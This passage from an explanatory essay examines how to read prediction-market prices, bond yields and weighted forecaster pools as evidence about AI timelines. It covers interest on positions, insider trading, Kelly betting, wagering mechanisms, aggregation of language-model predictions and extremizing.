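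To estimate *r*, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts that were close to certain. They selected markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, dropped those whose prices later reversed sharply, and found the highest prices for each length of time left until settlement. If even the safest contracts with 200 days left cost 98 cents, most of the two-cent discount probably compensates buyers for waiting. The estimate depends on how close to the top of the price range the cutoff is, so they used three cutoffs.

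They then checked whether these rates could explain why near-certain contracts look more underpriced the longer they have to run. The last column converts their results into percentage points per year of waiting.

| Where the line is drawn | Average yearly rate | Underpricing left per year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 6.1 points |
| Highest price | 3.06% | 3.2 points |
| Top 0.1% of prices | 4.36% | 2.4 points |
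| Top 0.5% of prices | 6.89% | 0.8 points |

On these figures, waiting accounts for 48% to 88% of the pattern, though the true share could be lower. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any real doubt left in the "near-certain" contracts would make their rates too high. They also removed markets that later reversed. Traders couldn't have identified those markets at the time, so some of the underpricing may have been reasonable caution about a reversal.

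Their rates can make a large difference to a long shot. Take a contract with three years to run, a "no" price of 85 cents, and traders who want 5% a year. Then D is e^(−0.15), or 0.861, and the probability of "no" is 0.85/0.861, or 98.8%. The probability of "yes" is then 1.2%, although "yes" costs 15 cents, so the price overstates the chance twelvefold. (If the 5% compounds once a year instead of continuously, the probability is 1.6% and the price overstates it about ninefold.)

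But a "yes" contract also pays out later. Somebody who pays 15 cents for it and wants 5% a year must think the probability is at least 0.15/0.861, or 17.4%. Applying the formula to both sides gives probabilities that add up to 116%, so it can't be right for both. Instead, it gives the limits of a range. Anyone who puts the probability between 1.2% and 17.4% expects to earn more by keeping their money elsewhere, so their opinion doesn't affect the 15-cent price.

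Most of the evidence also concerns horizons much shorter than three years. More than 90% of the daily prices in Gebele and Matthes's accuracy tests came from contracts with less than six months left.

### Why long-dated prices drift towards 50%

The true probability is more likely to be in the lower part of that range, because betting against a long shot ties up more money than betting on it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains this with a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. Suppose traders believe an event has a 20% chance. If "yes" falls to 18 cents, buying it returns 11% on average. If "yes" rises to 22 cents, correcting the price means buying "no" at 78 cents, which returns under 3% on average. Over two years, 11% may be enough to attract a trader but 3% is not, so traders correct prices that are too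 low but not those that are too high. For likely events, the same logic keeps prices too low, so in both cases prices end up nearer to 50% than traders' beliefs are.

Researchers disagree about the size of this bias. According to Maresca, Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade and found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at long horizons. Antweiler's model predicts about 6 points over two years. In Maresca's own experiment, lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points.

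The traders in that experiment were large language models. Maresca told half of them to tolerate a lot of risk and the other half a moderate amount, gave them other places to invest, and let them trade with one another. He set the true probability of each event himself and gave the traders the same information at both horizons, so his 0.72 points measure only the cost of waiting.

Page and Clemen could only compare prices with how often events happened, so their figure includes both the cost of waiting and everything else that distorts prices more when an event is further off, such as poorer information and people who enjoy betting on long shots. The simulated traders may also have traded more sensibly than people would. Maresca cites research in which language models trading with each other produced smaller price bubbles than people did.

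I expect the bias from waiting alone to be larger on a real exchange than in the simulation, and Gebele and Matthes's results suggest it is. If waiting explains at least half of a 6-point yearly gap, it lowers the prices of near-certain contracts by at least 3 points a year. This hardly matters for a contract at 50 cents. For one at 15 cents, Maresca's bias would imply a probability of about 14%, while Page and Clemen's would imply one between 4% and 10%.

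In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and measured the correction, on a log-odds scale, needed to make prices match outcomes. For Kalshi trades made more than a month before a contract closed, the correction varied widely by subject. A price of 15 cents corresponded to a probability of about 5% in politics and sport, 11% in finance and 16% in entertainment, ignoring a smaller adjustment for a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

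Le has no category for AI. A question about what a company will announce could resemble politics, finance or entertainment, so 5% to 16% is a fair range for a long-dated 15-cent contract if a reader knows nothing else about it. Le's corrections already include the cost of waiting, so a reader who also applies a settlement discount will count that cost twice.

### What interest on positions changes

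Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% rate on selected long-running markets in September 2025. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy that came with the longer horizon. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% they committed when settlement was four days away.

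If traders want a return of 5% a year and the exchange pays 4% interest, waiting costs them only 1% a year. The table shows the effect on the 15-cent example and on Kalshi's 44-cent contract for an announcement before 2030, which had about 3.7 years left in April 2026.

| "Yes" price | Time left | Range without interest | Range with 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | 3 years | 1.2% to 17.4% | 12.4% to 15.5% |
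| 44 cents | 3.7 years | 33% to 53% | 42% to 46% |

When exchanges pay interest on positions, the price of a long-term contract is, in theory, almost as easy to interpret as that of a short-term one. Two things could still widen the range of probabilities consistent with a price. Traders who would otherwise own shares may want a return much higher than 5%, and the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents pays $500, but if the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on only $250.

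Nobody has yet tested the policy on real contracts that run as long as an AGI forecast. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract lasting more than a year and a half had both opened and settled since the interest payments began. Gebele and Matthes found that prices of near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Interest should have this effect, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions.

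### Traders who work for the AI companies

OpenAI's employees are best placed to predict its announcements. The Information reports that companies have been rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

Bets by insiders might be welcome to someone who only wants to know the answer. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that insider trading is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers", because it moves the price towards the truth. There are signs that this happens. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that a market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out. The early buyers might have been employees, or outsiders who had noticed a public hint.

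The drawback is that other people may stop trading. Suppose a dealer thinks an announcement has a 15% chance of happening and offers to buy or sell "yes". Some of the people she trades with know the answer, and the rest choose a side at random. Anyone who buys from her may know the announcement is coming. To break even, she must set her prices as follows.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Dealer buys "yes" at | Dealer sells "yes" at |
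|---|---|---|
| None | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| 10% | 12.6 cents | 17.7 cents |
| 30% | 8.7 cents | 24.7 cents |

When 30% of traders are insiders, an outsider has to pay nearly 25 cents for "yes" even though the dealer puts the probability at 15%. An outsider who has carefully researched the question and arrived at 22% would expect to lose money by buying at that price, so the price reflects what insiders know but leaves out that research.

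Whether insiders' knowledge makes up for the loss of the outsiders they drive away depends on the question. Employees know a great deal about next month's product launch, and outsiders can add little. Nobody has confidential information that settles whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s, so a market on that question needs the outsiders. The AGI contracts fall in between, because they depend on an announcement that a few executives will decide on. In the last weeks before a deadline, those executives and their staff may know the outcome for certain.

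A sudden jump in such a price is still hard to interpret. The market had only $9,000 of open offers, so anyone with a few thousand dollars could have caused it. Prices in large trades don't seem to be reliably more accurate than prices in small ones. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the right probabilities than prices in single-contract trades, but the same pattern on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on.

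### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

The market for government bonds is vastly larger than any prediction market, and some economists think it contains a forecast of AI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher than they are. By transformative AI they mean AI that either causes explosive economic growth or threatens human extinction. Their argument rests on a standard formula:

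r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate *r* is the rate after inflation, *g* is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. The remaining term, ρ, is how much people discount the future for other reasons, including the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it.

If people expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. The same happens if people expect to be dead by then, because they would have no use for their savings. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

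Growth of 30% is not certain, so Chow and colleagues also calculated how much a chance of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real rate. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise produce growth of 30% a year.

| Investors' belief about transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
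| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never been above 5% in the countries and years they examined. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next few decades or markets were badly wrong. The share assigned to extinction hardly affects the predicted rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as that share goes from 0% to 100%.

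If the formula holds, there is strong evidence against investors expecting AI by 2032, but only weak evidence against their giving it a 10% or 20% chance by 2043. The 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues attribute this mainly to inflation, war and central banks. A half-point rise caused by AI would be impossible to pick out among changes of that size.

### Can anyone profit from expecting AI soon?

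Markets are usually right because people who spot an error can make money by correcting it. Critics of the argument replied that this doesn't work for transformative AI. Someone who bets on higher interest rates profits when rates rise, but if that happens only when AI arrives, she will be dead or, as with personal bets, too rich for the money to matter. She also can't sell her position beforehand at a good price, because the buyer and any later buyer would face the same problem.

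Chow and colleagues anticipated much of this. They point out that rates may rise years before AI arrives, as other investors come to expect it, which leaves time to enjoy the profits. An investor could sell borrowed bonds and buy them back more cheaply later. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated, inflation-linked American bonds would lose about 60% of its value. The bet fails if AI takes over so suddenly that markets cannot react.

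Their second suggestion, to borrow today at low rates and spend the money, works even then because nobody has to repay after extinction, as with the bank loans that Grilo's readers suggested. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average, and her gain doesn't depend on anyone else coming to agree with her.

The two answers show that an individual can profit, but not that doing so will move interest rates. Betting against bonds pays off only if many other people change their minds in time. Borrowing to spend works even if nobody else changes their mind, but a billionaire can't consume enough to affect the world's supply of savings, and tens of millions of households would have to save less to do that. Low rates may therefore reflect what ordinary savers expect, with little influence from a well-informed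 minority. I think this weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it, because large investors do sometimes move bond prices by betting on what others will believe next year.

Investors who expect rapid AI progress can also buy shares in chipmakers, and many have profited from doing so. Chow and colleagues give two reasons not to infer timelines from share prices. High prices can only reflect expectations of AI that leaves shareholders alive, and faster growth could even lower share prices by raising the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

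### Bond yields around model releases

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and other economists soon began to test it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how bond yields changed when companies released new AI models. (A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures.) The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

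Yields fell after the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the formula, they should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that transformative AI was closer.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the releases. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and correcting for the number of bonds tested, they got a p-value of 0.039. With 30 days on either side, it was 0.132. Doubling the smaller figure to allow for the choice of two windows gives 0.078. A second method, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same two windows. The evidence is suggestive, which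 is about the most one could hope for from 30 events whose windows often overlap.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus crowd's median date for AGI moved earlier afterward (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, which makes it more likely that the releases themselves affected yields.

Under the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' expectations for yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. These effects add up to an implausibly large total. Björkegren calculates from an earlier version of the study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together would have cut the yearly chance of extreme outcomes by 3 points. Investors would therefore have had to put that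 chance at 3% or more before the releases. Under the same theory, a chance that high would by itself have added about 3 points to interest rates at the end of 2022, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%.

Björkegren found mixed results across 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median release of a closed model, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about as much around the median open release. The effect across all 47 was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference according to whether Metaculus's date for AGI had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's subsequent result from a different set of releases.

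Open and closed models use much the same technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it rather than to how soon AGI would come. Release dates may also have coincided with other news.

### Reasons why AI could lower interest rates

Yields can fall even if investors expect as much from AI as before. The formula treats the economy as one person, who gets richer when the economy does. In practice, the gains may go mostly to people who own shares in AI companies. Everyone else may expect AI to take their jobs, and so save more in safe bonds.

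Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The extra return that investors demand for owning shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In such a world, a reader who looked only at bond yields would wrongly conclude that little was about to change.

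Whether interest rates rise or fall depends on the model's assumptions, though. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI's output depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise instead of falling.

In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung and James Paron offer an alternative to the view that falling yields are bad news for AI. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise their idea, faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it. Yields could also fall if AI makes rich people richer, because they save more of their income than others do.

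Even the basic link between growth and saving is open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A richer person has less use for an extra dollar if growth means more of the same goods, but people might save heavily if it brings new goods they want to afford, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life.

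Some evidence supports Chow and his co-authors. Andrews and Farboodi report that a 2026 version of the Chow paper finds higher real interest rates in countries where people expect faster growth, and where faster growth then occurs. But that comparison covers only ordinary growth rates, and the models in which AI lowers interest rates depend on AI replacing most human labour, which has never happened.

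Suppose a reader gives the standard formula a 60% chance of being right and otherwise expects interest rates to stay low whatever investors think about AI. If investors expect transformative AI within ten years, she might put the chance of low rates at 5% if the formula is right and 90% if it is wrong, or 39% overall. If investors don't expect it, she might put the chance at 90% either way. Low rates would then cut the odds that investors expect transformative AI within ten years by a factor of 2.3, so if she started with a 30% probability that they do, she should end up at about 16%. Her own forecast for AI should move by less, because investors may be wrong.

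## Turning stakes and scores into weights

A market price combines traders' beliefs but doesn't show how much weight each trader had, which depends on how they bet. Under one well-studied betting rule, each trader's weight is proportional to their money, which grows or shrinks with their forecasting scores. Stake weights and score weights then differ only because traders start with different amounts of money.

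### Betting by the Kelly rule

The Kelly rule tells a bettor what fraction of her wealth to stake so that it grows as fast as possible over a long series of bets. This is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. Suppose she holds a share *w* of all the traders' money and gives an event the probability *q*, while a "yes" contract costs *m*. If she spends a fraction *f* of her wealth on "yes", she ends up with w(1 − f + f/m) if the event happens and w(1 − f) if it doesn't. The expected logarithm is highest at

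f = (q − m)/(1 − m)

Putting this *f* back into the two amounts gives her wealth after the bet:

- w × q/m if the event happens;
- w × (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

If *q* is below *m*, she buys "no" instead, and the same two results hold. Each outcome therefore multiplies her wealth by her probability for that outcome divided by the market's probability for it.

The price follows from the fact that traders can only win money from each other. If the event happens, their shares add up to the sum of all the w × q, divided by *m*. The shares must still add up to 1, so

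m = sum of all the w × q

The price is a linear pool of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove this in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. They also point out that wealth moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would move a reader's trust between them.

Over many events the multipliers accumulate. If *S* is a trader's total logarithmic score and *M* is the total score of the market price,

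wealth now = starting wealth × e^(S − M)

### Three traders and three events

Suppose Nora starts with 80% of the money, and Omar and Lena with 10% each. They bet on three events by the Kelly rule.

| | Nora | Omar | Lena | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share of the money | 80% | 10% | 10% | |
| Belief about event 1, which happened | 40% | 70% | 20% | 41% |
| Share afterwards | 78% | 17% | 5% | |
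| Belief about event 2, which didn't happen | 50% | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Share afterwards | 70% | 24% | 6% | |
| Belief about event 3, which happened | 50% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Share afterwards | 58% | 33% | 9% | |

Omar's share after the first event, for instance, is 10% × 70/41, or 17%. Multiplying the probabilities each trader gave to the three outcomes yields 10% for Nora, 45% for Omar and 13% for Lena. Omar has by far the best record, but Nora still has more than half the money. If all three had started with equal amounts, Nora would now hold 15%, Omar 66% and Lena 19%.

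Suppose they then assign probabilities of 10%, 40% and 20%, in the same order, to an AI milestone. Weights based on their money give a combined forecast of 21%, and weights based only on their scores give 32%, a difference due entirely to how much money each had before the first bet.

A good forecaster can take a long time to overcome a poor start. If every event has a true chance of 70%, and Omar says 70% each time while Nora says 55%, Omar gains about 0.047 in logarithmic score per event on average. He needs about 44 such events to make up for having an eighth of her money, and about 146 if she starts out a thousand times richer. Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 settles once. Until many bets like it have resolved, stake weights on AI timelines will mostly record who was rich at the start. (Traders can also make money earlier by selling when the price moves,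 but that rewards them for predicting other traders.)

Starting wealth is sometimes relevant. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, note that if accurate people tend to grow richer over time, a wealth-weighted average may predict better than an unweighted one. This is plausible on a site like NewsFutures, where people could only get rich by forecasting, but less so for someone who made a fortune in property and now bets on AI.

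### How fast a market learns

The market eventually gives more weight to traders who forecast better. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that its total logarithmic score never trails a trader's by more than ln(1/w), where *w* is that trader's starting share of the money. This follows because the trader's current share is w × e^(S − M), where S and M are the total scores of the trader and the market, and a share cannot exceed 1.

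Omar's limit is ln 10, or about 2.3, and after three events the market was 1.2 behind him. Over a hundred events, a gap of 2.3 averages a trivial 0.023 per event, but on a single event it would let the market give the outcome only a tenth of the probability that Omar gave it. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, but it is of little use to a reader forecasting only one milestone.

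In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and random, fixed beliefs about the chance of an event that was repeated many times. After the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its chance was about two-thirds, and the price closely followed the observed frequency. The price adjusted only because money moved between traders over repeated rounds, which AI timelines don't offer.

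Many bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who stakes a fifth of it behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is 20% her own opinion and 80% the market price. Each trader's weight in the price is proportional to her wealth times the fraction of the Kelly amount she stakes. If Nora staked a tenth of the Kelly amount on the first event, she would count like someone with a tenth of her money, and the price would be 44% instead of 41%. Smaller stakes also slow the market's learning, because accurate bettors gain wealth more slowly. A full Kelly bettor who gives an outcome twice the market's probability doubles her money if it happens, while one who stakes a fifth gains only 20%.

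The size of a bet is still not a good weight. On the first event, Nora barely disagreed with the price, so she risked only 2% of all the traders' money, while Omar and Lena risked about 5% each. Weighting the forecasts by these amounts would give Nora a weight of 16% and produce a combined forecast of 44%, although she had a weight of 80% in the actual price. Under the Kelly rule, people bet more when they disagree more with the price, so weighting forecasters by the size of their bets gives extra influence to those with unusual views.

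### When the price is not the average belief

Traders who don't follow the Kelly rule can produce a different price from the same beliefs. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed traders who care only about their expected winnings and have a fixed budget. If such a trader thinks the event is even slightly more likely than the price implies, she bets her whole budget on "yes", and if she thinks it is even slightly less likely, she bets it all on "no".

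A dollar buys about three "yes" contracts at 33 cents each, or one and a half "no" contracts at 67 cents. Each "yes" needs a matching "no", so twice as much money must be on "no". More generally, the price settles where it equals the share of money held by people whose probability for "yes" is above the price.

Suppose traders' beliefs about an AI milestone are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, with an average of 10%. Kelly bettors with equal wealth would set the price at 10 cents. Manski's traders would set it at 16.7 cents, because a sixth of them believe the chance is above 16.7%. Manski adds that Ali found the same condition in 1977 for bets on two-horse races, and suggested it as a reason why long shots win less often than their odds imply.

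If a reader knows only the price, Manski's model puts the average belief anywhere between m² and 2m − m².

| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.3% | 10% |
| 15 cents | 2% | 28% |
| 44 cents | 19% | 69% |

The extremes require odd sets of beliefs. At a price of 15 cents, the average is lowest if 85% of the money belongs to people who think the event impossible and the rest to people who put its probability just above 15%. It is highest if 85% belongs to people who put the probability just below 15% and the rest to people who are certain the event will happen. The price stays the same if traders move their beliefs partway towards it after seeing it, because no one's belief crosses the price.

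Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had chosen the most extreme case, because people rarely bet everything they have on a small disagreement. They calculated prices for traders with various attitudes to risk, and found that when beliefs were spread over about ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) also found that the price depends on risk aversion and the spread of beliefs. In a postscript, Manski accepted that the price equals the budget-weighted average belief if traders maximise the expected logarithm of their winnings, but maintained that interpreting real prices is "a subtle matter".

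Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested their claim on the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. These two figures limit the possible distributions of beliefs. For every distribution and attitude to risk that they tried, the average belief was close to 55%.

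That was an easy case, because they found that prices are most reliable near 50 cents. The gap grows when prices are close to 0 or 100 cents and when beliefs are widely spread. They also warn that their conclusion may not hold if traders fall into two opposed camps. Beliefs about AGI are widely spread, and many AGI contracts are cheap, so the reply is less reassuring about a 10-cent AGI contract than about a contract on an ordinary election.

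### Wagering on a stated probability

People can also stake money on a probability directly, without a price. In a wagering mechanism, everybody reports a probability and puts down a wager, and the organiser shares out the pot once the outcome is known. The best-known version is the weighted-score mechanism, which Nicolas Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2008. Each person's profit or loss is

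own wager × (own score − average score of everybody, weighted by wagers)

where the score is any proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Take three people who give an AI milestone 40%, 10% and 4%, and who wager $500, $100 and $400.

| Forecast | Wager | Result if the milestone arrives | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $500 | +$134.82 | −$39.18 |
| 10% | $100 | −$18.04 | +$7.16 |
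| 4% | $400 | −$116.78 | +$32.02 |

If the milestone arrives, the scores are 0.64, 0.19 and 0.08, and their weighted average is 0.37. The person who said 40% wins $500 × (0.64 − 0.37), or about $135.

Each column always adds up to zero, so the organiser never has to put in money. The two parts of the formula cancel because each person's wager times her score, summed over everyone, equals the total wager times the weighted average score. A person's profit is highest on average when she reports what she believes. Her report affects only her own score. That score also enters the average she is compared with, but only in proportion to her share of the wagers, so raising it always raises her profit. A proper score is highest on average when she reports her beliefs.

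According to Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Lambert and colleagues proved that only mechanisms of this kind satisfy a list of reasonable requirements. These include balancing the budget, rewarding honesty, treating everyone alike and giving nobody a reason to split a wager among false identities.

The first of the mechanism's two weaknesses as a source of weights, which Chen and colleagues observe, is that people lose only a small part of their wagers even in the worst case. In the example, the person who said 4% wagered $400 but lost only $117 when the milestone arrived, so the $400 overstates what she had at stake. Chen and colleagues propose a lottery for the entire pot, in which each person's chance of winning is proportional to what she would have received under the ordinary rules. If the milestone arrived,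 the three people would have chances of 63%, 8% and 28% of winning all $1,000. Expected payments stay the same, but everyone can now lose the full wager.

A forecaster can also profit without knowing anything. Suppose two people have each wagered $100, one on a forecast of 20% and the other on 80%. Whatever happens, their average score is 0.66. A third person who sees their reports, wagers $100 and forecasts 50% scores 0.75 and makes $6 either way. Her forecast is just the average of the other two, which the reader could have calculated.

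### Paying for improvements to a forecast

Robin Hanson's automated dealer is an example of a market scoring rule. Traders change a single public forecast one after another, and each receives a constant times the improvement they make to the forecast's logarithmic score.

Take a constant of $100 and a forecast that starts at 50%. The same three people now move it in turn.

| Change to the forecast | Result if the milestone arrives | Result if it doesn't |
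|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | −$22 | +$18 |
| 40% to 10% | −$139 | +$41 |
| 10% to 4% | −$92 | +$6 |
| Total | −$253 | +$65 |

The intermediate forecasts cancel out of the total, so the dealer's result depends only on the first and last forecasts. Even if the last forecast is exactly right, at 0% or 100%, the dealer loses no more than $100 × ln 2, or about $69. This is the most the organiser pays to subsidise information.

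The final forecast here is 4%, while weighting the same three beliefs by the earlier wagers gives 22.6%. The market scoring rule gives all the weight to the last person to trade instead of averaging. This works well if she has taken the others' trades into account and moves the forecast only as far as her own evidence justifies. Her budget also limits how far she can move it. Lowering the forecast from 10% to 4% could cost her $92, and with $50 she could lower it only to about 6%.

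### Language models that learn how much to wager

None of these mechanisms specifies how much a person should wager. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that under the weighted-score formula, someone who wants to maximise expected profit should wager either nothing or the maximum. Wagers then show who expects to beat the others, but not by how much.

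Their remedy, published in July 2026, is to pay each participant

wager × (own score − others' score − c × wager)

where *c* is a constant and the others' score excludes the participant's own report and wager. If she expects to outscore the others by *A*, her expected profit is wager × A − c × wager², which is highest at a wager of A/(2c). With *c* at one half, the best wager simply equals her expected advantage. Somebody who expects to do worse than the others wagers nothing and drops out. The organiser may have to add money, but no more than half a unit per question if scores run from 0 to 1.

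Luo and colleagues tested the formula on four small open language models, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' answers unchanged and trained a small additional network for each model, which took the model's internal state as input and output a wager. They trained these networks using the payouts on questions with known answers. The table shows how often the combined answer was right on new questions.

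| Test | Equal weights | Weighted by the models' own confidence | Weighted by learned wagers | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 87.4% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Learned wagers beat equal weights in every test, including the science questions, where the networks had trained only on MMLU. But they beat the best single model only on the medical questions. A centralised program with access to all four models' internal states did slightly better than the wagers on each test.

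Weighting by the models' confidence was less reliable, and on the medical questions it made the combined answer worse than equal weights did. A synthetic forecasting test shows one way this can happen. One of four copies of the same model received evidence that often made the right answer less certain. That copy became more accurate but less confident, so confidence weighting favoured the copies without the evidence. The combined forecast's error (its divergence from the correct probabilities, where 0 is perfect) was 0.26 with equal weights, 0.61 with confidence weights and 0.02 with learned wagers. With twelve copies, only one of which had the evidence, the error with learned wagers rose to 0.13, still far below the 0.49 with equal weights.

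Something similar could easily happen with AI timelines if the people who have studied the question most closely end up with the widest distributions. The wagers are harder to copy because the networks learned when to wager from many questions of the same kind with known answers, and there are no past AGI arrivals to train on. None of the tests involved real future events.

Luo and colleagues also analyse a version in which participants wager all their money on each question, and a participant's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the combined forecast gave it. Their money then follows Bayes' rule, as it does among Kelly bettors. But this score isn't proper, because a forecaster who wanted to maximise her expected money on the next question could gain by exaggerating.

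### The Good Judgment formula

A reader who has forecasters' past scores can compute weights without anyone betting money. The Good Judgment Project did this for its team polls, using a formula that Atanasov and colleagues describe in three steps.

1. Keep only recent forecasts. For ordinary teams, the project used the newest 20% on each question, and for superforecasters the newest 73%.
2. Give more weight to people with good past Brier scores. The most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one in ordinary teams, and 13 times among superforecasters. People also gained weight if they updated often, spent more time on the site or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these mattered less.
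3. Average the forecasts, then push the result away from 50%.

The factor of 16 applied to a crowd of 430. If everyone else had the median weight, the top forecaster would have had 16/445 of the total, or 3.6%. In a panel of three, the same factor would give the best forecaster at least 89%, so the result would mostly reflect one person's forecast. Readers who weigh a handful of AI forecasters therefore can't use the same factor.

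The project fitted all its settings to earlier seasons and then applied them to new questions, so the results are a fair test. The scores are Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Final season, 136 questions | Plain average | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The formula lowered the score by 11% for ordinary forecasters and by 6% for superforecasters. Weighting is only one of its three steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone. But in the project's experiment with traders who also stated their beliefs, weighting by past accuracy helped much more than the final step of moving the forecast away from 50%.

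Choosing a panel by past accuracy is a form of weighting that gives panel members equal weights and everyone else zero. Atanasov and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which small crowds with good records beat larger, less selective ones.

### Pushing an average away from 50%

The last step of the formula is called extremizing. If the average forecast is *p*, the new forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

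When *a* is 1, the average stays the same. The project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. At 1.5, an average of 13% becomes 5.5%, and an average of 70% becomes 78%.

Extremizing helps because an average ignores how forecasters' evidence adds up. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves her to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but somebody who knew both facts would square the odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at 84%. Setting *a* to 2 gives the same answer. If both people had read the same report, 70% would already be right and *a* should be 1.

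Atanasov and colleagues also tried extremizing prices from the superforecasters' market. With a value of 1.32, which had worked best on the previous season's market prices, the Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The best value for the new season was 1.75, which would have improved the score only slightly more, to 0.158.

Extremizing AI timelines calls for caution for two reasons. Forecasters mostly share the same public evidence, such as benchmark scores and company announcements, so the correct *a* may be close to 1. Extremizing also narrows a distribution of dates around its median. If a panel on average gives AGI a 13% chance by 2030 and an 87% chance by 2070, setting *a* to 1.5 changes these to 5.5% and 94.5%. The panel then seems far surer of the date, and the chance of AGI by 2030, which matters most to readers concerned about an early arrival, falls by more than half.

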